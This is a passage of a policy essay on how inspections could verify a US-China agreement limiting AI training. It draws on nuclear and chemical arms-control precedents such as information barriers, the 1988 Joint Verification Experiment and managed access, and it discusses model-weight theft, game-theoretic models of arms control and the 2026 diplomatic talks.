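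A data-centre operator could similarly cover a rack's wiring with panels and leave the serial numbers visible. Inspectors could still count the chips, but they would struggle to find a cable that bypassed the taps, because they would need to examine the same wiring the operator wanted to hide.

### Information barriers

An inspector's measurements can themselves reveal secrets. In July 1989 Soviet and American physicists tested ways to detect a nuclear warhead on a missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, as Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) recounts. An American detector on the missile's launch tube picked up gamma rays from uranium and plutonium. Each radioactive material gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a detailed reading can show what a warhead contains and give clues to how its parts are arranged.

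An information barrier keeps a detector's readings inside a sealed box. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices for stored weapons material. The detector sends its data to a simple computer in the box, which checks whether plutonium is present, whether it is weapons-grade and whether there is more than an agreed amount. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each check.

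Negotiators have to fix the questions beforehand, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a number. If an inspector could change the agreed mass after each answer, ten answers would be enough to find the true mass to within about a thousandth of the original range. Someone inspecting AI training could find the size of a run in the same way if allowed to keep asking whether it was larger than a new figure.

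Both sides also have to trust the box. Inspectors may fear that the host rigged it to show a green light, while the host may fear that it stores the reading. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly built a prototype to study this problem, but no arms treaty has relied on an information barrier to verify warheads. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials objected to CargoScan partly because it stored its images on tape.

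The isolated recomputation rooms proposed for data centres apply the same idea to AI. If inspectors received 5,000 yes-or-no verdicts, the verdicts could carry at most 5,000 bits (625 bytes), or about a hundred words of text. That would be far too little to copy a model, but a hundred well-chosen words about how a developer trained it could be valuable.

### Rehearsals in Nevada and Kazakhstan

The 1990 testing rules followed a long argument over how to measure the size of nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. At first the United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. The US government put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

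The Reagan administration considered this too inaccurate and wanted to use a method called CORRTEX at the test site. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measure how quickly it shortens. A faster shock wave means a larger explosion.

Analysing the radioactive debris was an on-site alternative to CORRTEX. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, explains that this analysis can reveal how a bomb was designed and how well it worked. That was one reason experts rarely considered it for treaties.

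The CORRTEX cable posed a similar danger. According to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, a cable near the bomb tends to pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which contains design information. Engineers therefore designed the equipment not to measure the pulse. Visitors would also spend about ten weeks at the site and could watch the preparations, so the Americans planned how to work around them.

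In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try out their monitoring methods at each other's nuclear test sites, according to Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. In this Joint Verification Experiment, both teams brought their own equipment to one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. An American official told reporters that the Nevada test cost $25 million and had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. For the test in Kazakhstan, the Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig.

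The results did not show that CORRTEX was more accurate. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts press reports that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic instruments measured it at 140. The CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by less than the method's stated error of 30 percent, so they did not prove a violation. A one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

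The White House nevertheless said the experiments had shown CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). Under the 1990 rules, inspectors could use CORRTEX for tests above 50 kilotons, take seismic measurements inside the testing country, and make on-site inspections for tests above 35 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

The rehearsal helped because each government had seen the other's team work at its own test site and could judge what the visitors had learned. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists mattered more than developing the procedures. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment* credits this cooperation with making the treaty's approval possible.

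van der Vink and Paine are less impressed. They argue that seismic estimates could have been just as accurate if the two countries had shared data from past tests, and that American officials promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret explosion, because technicians have to install the cable in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some in the government regarded this limitation as a virtue. A government that disliked an AI agreement could likewise spend years demanding a better tap.

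The United States and China could hold a similar rehearsal with a model that contained no secrets. Each could run an agreed training job on 1,000 chips while the other measured the computation, and they could then compare the measurement with the known amount. At $2 per chip per hour, a month's work would cost each side about $1.4 million, much less than the explosion in Nevada cost. The rehearsal would test the instruments and the escorts, but not how well either would work at a site hundreds of times larger.

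### Trial inspections at chemical plants

Chemical companies had trade secrets to protect, and many at first feared the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators and companies tested its inspections before the treaty was finished. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that American officials spent three days in February 1989 inspecting a West Virginia plant owned by the chemical company Akzo. Akzo had volunteered under an agreement between the government and the Chemical Manufacturers Association. Sweden, Hungary, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union had held similar trials, and governments eventually conducted more than 40.

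The association's president, Frederick Webber, told senators in April 1997 that the industry had at first shared many of the critics' concerns. It had helped to write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, put them through repeated "live-fire tests", and tried out the declaration forms. Webber said that protecting confidential information had been the industry's top priority and that the treaty did so. The industry also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because it exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year and treaty members would have to restrict some trade with countries that stayed out.

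The main protection was managed access, under which the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a sensitive area, and limit chemical analysis to checking for substances relevant to the treaty. The host may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It must make every reasonable effort to offer other proof for whatever it withholds.

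For routine visits, the government and the international inspectorate could settle many of these limits beforehand in an agreement for each plant. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department expected about 40 such visits a year to American commercial plants and promised that companies could attend the negotiations over these agreements. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advises plants to identify their confidential information before inspectors arrive. Under the U.S. Code, confidential business information that the government obtains through the treaty is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, with some exceptions.

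Smaller companies were harder to persuade. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, which had about 200 employees, told the senators that makers of common chemicals had little to lose, because competitors could already buy the technology or read about it. Dixie made specialised products with methods it had developed itself. An inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the temperature, pressure, ingredients and reaction time, and Dixie would permanently lose its advantage. AI developers are more like Dixie, because much of their advantage comes from unpublished training methods.

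Mock inspections also showed how much inspectors could learn from a small sample. Bailey told the same Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that researchers had identified some key ingredients of secret rocket propellant formulas without entering the production buildings, using soil and water collected within a few metres of them. At an industrial chemical plant, researchers could detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended. Many of the techniques used in the propellant test would not be part of a treaty inspection, but the chemical-plant tests needed only the inspectors' standard equipment. Bailey also warned that an inspector could secretly take a sample with a handkerchief.

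### The American exemptions

Congress considered the treaty's own protections insufficient. BIS lists the Senate's conditions for approving the treaty in April 1997 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Together they forbid sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis, and let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. American rules also exempted many plants from declaring mixtures that contained low concentrations of covered chemicals.

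The American ban on exporting samples protects trade secrets, but it weakens the evidence. Inspectors normally analyse samples on site with portable equipment. If the result is unclear, the treaty lets them send portions to approved laboratories in other countries, so that the accused state does not control the test. Under the ban, a disputed American sample could go only to a laboratory in the United States. Other members could demand the same privilege, and India reportedly adopted a similar ban.

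The president's right to refuse inspections is more damaging, because the treaty does not let an accused state block a challenge inspection. Nobody knows whether a president would use this power, but any other government can cite it as an excuse to refuse inspections.

A ban on taking samples away could work in an AI agreement if the inspecting side had its own computers in the isolated room, because the data would never need to leave the site. A general right to refuse access would be hard to allow, because operators could keep inspectors out for the few weeks that a large training run can take, and the inspectors' other rights would then be of little use.

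### What an AI facility has to hide

An AI data centre contains several kinds of secrets, and a measure that protects one may do little for another:

| Secret | Most suitable remedy | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the internal numbers of a finished model | Isolated room with strict limits on what leaves | Yes, but a single failure could expose the whole model |
| Training methods | Managed access and a fixed list of yes-or-no questions | Partly |
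| Customer data | Fingerprints outside the site, with the original data kept inside | Yes |
| Cluster layout | Covers, escorts and fixed routes | Partly, because inspectors need to examine cables |
| Total computing capacity | Restrictions on who may see the figures | No, because inspectors need the figures |
| Military use | Separate buildings with a limited number of chips | Partly, depending on the threshold |

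Customer data is the easiest secret to protect because inspectors have no need to read it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes an even less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work. An honest operator's chips would often be busy too, so the auditor would need another way to find out why a chip did not respond.

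Training methods are harder to protect. To repeat part of a training run, the computers in the isolated room need the developer's code and data, so the developer has to load its secrets onto a machine that the other side supplied. Inspectors who interview engineers or examine a faulty job may also learn a method by accident. An escort can stop an engineer from answering a question, but has no remedy once an inspector has heard the answer.

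Governments could agree to keep some buildings used for military work closed to inspectors and limit the number of chips inside. A building with 5,000 chips as fast as an H100, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations, which might be acceptable if that were the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25, the same building could reach it in 58 days, so the chip limit would have to be much lower. Inspectors would also need to confirm the number of chips and check that no fast cable linked them to chips elsewhere.

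### Copying a model

A spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who glimpses a missile design still needs engineers, factories, materials and flight tests to build the missile. Anyone with suitable chips and software can start using the copied model almost at once, and can train it further to remove restrictions that its developer added. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and even a developer who does notice cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

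In other respects weights are easier to protect than a missile. Nobody can learn them by looking at a rack, and nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A thief has to move a large amount of data, so even an imperfect barrier can help a great deal. The table compares a one-terabyte model with a 30-page description of how to train it, which would take up about 100 kilobytes:

| Speed of a secret leak | Time to copy the model | Time to copy the description |
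|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 250,000 years | 9 days |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | Less than a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Less than a second |

If guards could keep hidden transmissions below a kilobit per second, they would protect the weights very well but do little to protect the training methods. The methods are more like a missile design, in that a person could memorise them but would still need chips, data and skilled staff to use them.

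Baker argues that governments have already accepted inspectors near nuclear secrets, so they could accept them near AI secrets if researchers develop secure ways to check the chips. The precedent is useful, but an inspector at an SS-20 base could not have stolen a working missile, whereas an inspector at a data centre might be able to copy a model's weights. A government might therefore reasonably demand stronger protection for weights than it did for missiles.

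Hackers and employees, as well as inspectors, might steal weights. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Unless companies have improved since then, a foreign intelligence service would probably find it easier to hack a developer or bribe an employee than to plant a spy on an escorted inspection team. The searches, guarded exits and monitored cables that an agreement required could make those thefts harder too.

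Stolen weights also lose value as developers release better models, whereas a missile design can remain useful for decades. This limits the damage from a single theft, but a hidden device that went unnoticed for two years could copy each new model in turn.

### What inspectors would learn anyway

Even if every barrier worked, inspectors would learn roughly how many chips a site had, how quickly it was growing and how heavily it was used. They might notice that a large training run had begun and guess when the new model would be ready. The example agreement is meant to reveal some of this, but a rival company could also benefit from the figures, so the joint secretariat would have to keep them from its members' own AI developers.

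Inspectors could also learn where an attack would do the most damage. Satellites already show where the large sites are, and Baker notes that Washington and Moscow gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But a visit might also reveal which hall held the most important cluster, or which single cable or pump it depended on. Keeping inspectors to fixed routes could hide some of this, but they would still see much of it if they had to trace the cables and check the power meters. A government could move its most important work to another building after each visit, but that would make the next inspection harder.

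The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. In 1990 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that Soviet agents might target American inspectors in the Soviet Union. Inspectors at a data centre could also reveal secrets through their requests. If they asked to see a particular room or a particular day's records because of an employee's tip, the host might be able to work out who had talked.

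## Whether the United States and China would accept such access

Escorts, isolated rooms and limited instruments reduce what inspectors can learn, but some risk of revealing secrets always remains. Each government would have to decide whether the warning it gained was worth the information it gave away. Political scientists have studied when states accept that trade-off, and their explanation fits AI fairly well.

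### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement would save both sides a great deal of money. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. But inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

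In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or race ahead than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement.

Leaving out a discount for future gains, the transparency requirement is

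[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides gain from having the agreement, G is what a cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the other side finds out, either from monitoring or because the new weapon has become obvious.

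Suppose that λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. The detection rate the agreement needs then rises quickly with the prize for cheating:

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 37.5% |
| 40 | 62.5% |
| 50 | 87.5% |

The security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. One of the two states will walk away if the watching state's potential gain from exploiting what it has learned, plus the inspected state's potential gain from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, exceeds the agreement's total value to both. So if an agreement needs a 62.5 percent chance of detection, and any access that gives more than 50 percent exposes too much, no agreement is possible. A better monitoring instrument might change that, but more skilled diplomacy could not.

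The model shows that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of access would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore does not prevent arms control.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the INF Treaty became possible when the danger from inspection came to seem mild, although Gorbachev's change of policy strongly influenced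 how Moscow saw that danger.

The history supports the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge the danger largely from what officials believed and said at the time. Officials can complain of espionage when they have other reasons to refuse access, much as Soviet diplomats appealed to sovereignty in 1946.

### How AI fits the theory

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be most dangerous when the weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses complicate arms control agreements. Daley borrows its comparison between a missile silo, which is large, fixed and plainly military, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster is somewhere in between, because it is easy to see but an outsider cannot tell what it is for.

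The danger would differ between the two countries. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspection is safer where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them, which describes the United States better than China. But American developers have training methods that Chinese developers would like to copy. Each government could reasonably believe that identical inspection rights would harm it more than they would harm its rival.

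Two of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. In the model, arming usually takes many periods, so the watching state has time to react. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in two days, so the two governments would have to detect and respond to a violation within hours. The model also assumes no false alarms, but AI monitoring would produce many.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may collect, which leaves doubts about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand a stricter standard. Inspectors then need more access to meet that standard, and the fear of spying grows.

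Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes how domestic opponents of a complete test ban argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but success depended on the local rock and on whether anyone noticed the digging. Opponents assumed the conditions that best suited a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be. Seismology could narrow that disagreement, but it could not settle how much risk was tolerable. Critics of an AI agreement could raise the possibility of a hidden computing cluster in the same way.

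Better analysis software could let inspectors find violations in less data, but Daley argues that a rival could use that software to find secrets in the same data. A series of dull reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or its chips break down. The receiving state can also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better tools.

Whether Daley is right depends on what kind of data leaves the site. No software can extract more information than the inspecting side received. Suppose an isolated room issues 5,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing through an innocent fault. The average information in those verdicts is

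5,000 × [−0.001 × log₂(0.001) − 0.999 × log₂(0.999)] ≈ 57 bits,

or about seven letters of text. Improvements in AI do not raise that figure, or the 5,000-bit limit that would apply to rigged equipment, though a rival might learn more by combining the verdicts with other evidence.

For power readings, Daley is right that detection and disclosure rise together. Hourly readings produce 8,760 numbers a year for each site, and a large training run could show up as a long stretch of steady load. Better software could infer quite a lot from that pattern. Monthly totals would disclose less, but a two-day run would be less than 7 percent of a month's use at full load, which inspectors could easily mistake for an accounting error.

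Daley wants negotiators to design for "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown ways to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture that these methods would work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

Better tools might also make some inspections unnecessary. Coe and Vaynman attribute the first SALT agreement partly to growing confidence that each side could watch the other from outside. Software that found hidden data centres in satellite images and trade records could have a similar effect, since neither government would have to admit inspectors. It would help much less in determining what the chips at a known site were computing.

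### Technical optimists and political sceptics

Baker concluded from a 2023 comparison with nuclear treaties that, with preparation, checking AI limits would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed. Researchers would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips, and governments would need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Harack and colleagues also thought a few years of serious effort would be enough preparation for data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty on superintelligence relies on the small number of chip producers and on moving chips into monitored sites.

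Panda and McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, are warier. They observe that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification but that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacles, and they expect the same for AI. Panda also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche on the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but he and McKeon treat verification as one of the few areas where the comparison is useful. The comparison needs care because nuclear verification ranges from very intrusive INF inspections to remote sensors that detect nuclear tests.

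These writers disagree less than they seem to. Baker and Harack mostly ask whether inspection could work if both governments wanted it, while Panda and McKeon ask whether they would ever want it. The remaining dispute is over how much technical progress can change a government's mind. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that it can, if a new device detects more while revealing less. But the CORRTEX dispute is a warning that a government can also demand better technology as a way to delay.

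### A leader's reasons to refuse

Daley concedes that a country expecting its lead in AI to become permanent would have the clearest reason to refuse. A warning system helps the trailing country catch up, and a permanent monopoly would be a very large G in the model above.

Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the American lead in AI "of utmost importance" and said the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. If Bessent is right, the lead that makes China willing to negotiate also gives Washington less reason to make concessions.

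NIPP (2026), from an American defence think tank, argues that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In its view, courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The paper compares this with Germany after Versailles and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. Those precedents do not establish what Beijing intends now, and fear of cheating is normally a reason to ask for inspectors. The argument is strongest for undeclared sites because inspection works least well there.

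The country leading in AI might still sign. It may doubt that its lead will last, or fear that a rival will steal its models. It may also come to believe, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does, that nobody could control a superintelligent system, which would make winning the race worthless. It can also ask for favourable terms, such as a high threshold. The Baruch Plan offered terms of this kind, since the United States would have given up its bombs last. Moscow recognised that the plan favoured the United States, and Beijing would probably recognise the same bias in a similar American offer.

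### The talks of 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they are not publicly discussing inspections. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthrough.

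*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's announcement, which matches the American one almost word for word. The main difference is that Beijing wrote "AI" where Washington wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for the technology. The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, found no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, treaties specified the contents and deadlines of the messages that the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled.

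The next exchange was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists Bessent's agenda items as testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control, and the incident channel. Verification was not among them. It also does not appear in his remarks to reporters after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The officials may have discussed it privately.

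Bessent's main news from Shenzhen was an understanding on military AI. He first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then, more narrowly, as a rule that no major operation should begin without a human involved. A drone choosing a single target on its own might break the broad version but not the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

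A promise about military uses of AI would be harder to inspect than a limit on training, because each side would have to understand how the other's forces use AI, which both keep secret. Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, and a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* declined to call even that an agreement.

### Official attitudes to inspection

Trump's public position is hard to reconcile with an inspectorate. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An agreement between two countries need not involve global governance, but critics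 could easily make that objection to a joint secretariat with access to company records.

Washington is also trying to slow China down. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips and on renting them abroad. Beijing could suspect that a register of its chips would help American officials identify what to restrict next.

Xi's position sounds more favourable, but calling for safety does not commit China to admitting inspectors. Molotov endorsed international inspection in 1946 and nothing came of it. China has not said in any of the statements described here whether it would open its data centres, and its record on nuclear weapons is discouraging. In November 2025 it published a white paper on arms control, its first comprehensive statement since outside analysts identified a large expansion of its nuclear forces in 2021. Arms Control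 Today found no acknowledgement of the build-up in the paper. China may be similarly unwilling to list its AI chips by serial number.

China already accepts some foreign inspection. It admits international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it brought an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force in 2002, though nuclear-armed states accept much narrower safeguards than others. China might therefore find an international team easier to accept than an American one. The United States dislikes international bodies, which could make such a team harder for it to accept.

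Attitudes can change quickly. Vaynman, in a 2026 book, argues that upheaval inside a rival, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control. States that already expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. That fits the late 1980s, when Gorbachev was the new Soviet leader, but researchers cannot arrange such a change.

### Company employees and domestic auditors

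Some of the pressure for limits comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing AI development. Panda and McKeon wrote about similar calls in September and thought it fair to ask how anyone would know whether companies and foreign competitors were keeping their word. Employees cannot consent to foreign inspectors on a government's behalf, but they would run much of the monitoring equipment.

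American companies are also starting to admit auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September. In Illinois, a law signed in July will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

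A treaty could build on these audits. Companies will have to keep records that an outsider can follow, and they will learn which rooms and files they can show without exposing trade secrets. Auditors will gain experience checking AI developers under confidentiality rules. Rehearsals similarly made American chemical companies more comfortable with inspection.

The audits would not give China any access, though. The auditors work for the companies, and Beijing has no reason to trust them. The auditors will mainly look at how a developer manages safety, which may not require a count of chips or a record of every large training run. The six companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which own many of the data centres where other firms train models. A company can also abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than a government can leave a treaty.

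A treaty could use domestic auditors without trusting them, much as nuclear safeguards use national records. Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors test those accounts independently. Suppose American auditors had approved 1,000 reports on training runs, 5 percent of them false. Foreign inspectors who rechecked 50 at random would have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one false report. Checking a sample would take far less work than checking every report, but the inspectors would still need the right to see the original evidence, which neither the accord nor the Illinois law gives them.

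### What the two countries could try first

Several proposals would let the governments learn something before either had to admit an inspector:

| First step | Consent needed | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Use the incident channel regularly | Already agreed in principle | Whether each side answers, and how fast |
| Exchange between verification experts | Permission to travel and talk | Shared definitions and a list of real disagreements |
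| Parallel tests in each country | None from the other side | Detection rates, leaks and delays |
| Joint rehearsal on a harmless model | Both governments | Whether each side believes the other's measurements |
| Early, incomplete inspection system | Both governments, and probably new laws | Whether legal powers and procedures work |

The incident channel is the easiest for the United States and China to accept. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) treats it as a first step in reducing risk. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not test any method of inspection.

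Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and advise governments to assemble technical advisers now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Daley wants joint testing to begin before either government has a negotiating position to defend. The Group of Scientific Experts is a good precedent. It developed and tested much of the monitoring system that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty later adopted, but it took two decades, and AI negotiators could not wait that long. Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

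The testers would make their results harder to dismiss by agreeing beforehand on what kind of cheating to look for, disclosing who was paying, publishing error ranges and letting others repeat the work. A panel that both countries trusted could review the sensitive parts, so that nobody had to publish details that would help a country evade detection. Opponents could still reject the findings, but they would find it harder to raise the same technical objection each time an agreement came close.

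Parallel testing, in which each country tries to defeat its own taps and meters, looks like the best place to begin. Small technical pilots already exist, and neither country would have to show the other any real models. If the results were encouraging, the two could hold a joint rehearsal, like the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment for nuclear tests. Bessent's agenda already includes comparing ways to test models before release, so adding ways to measure training compute would be a fairly small step. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
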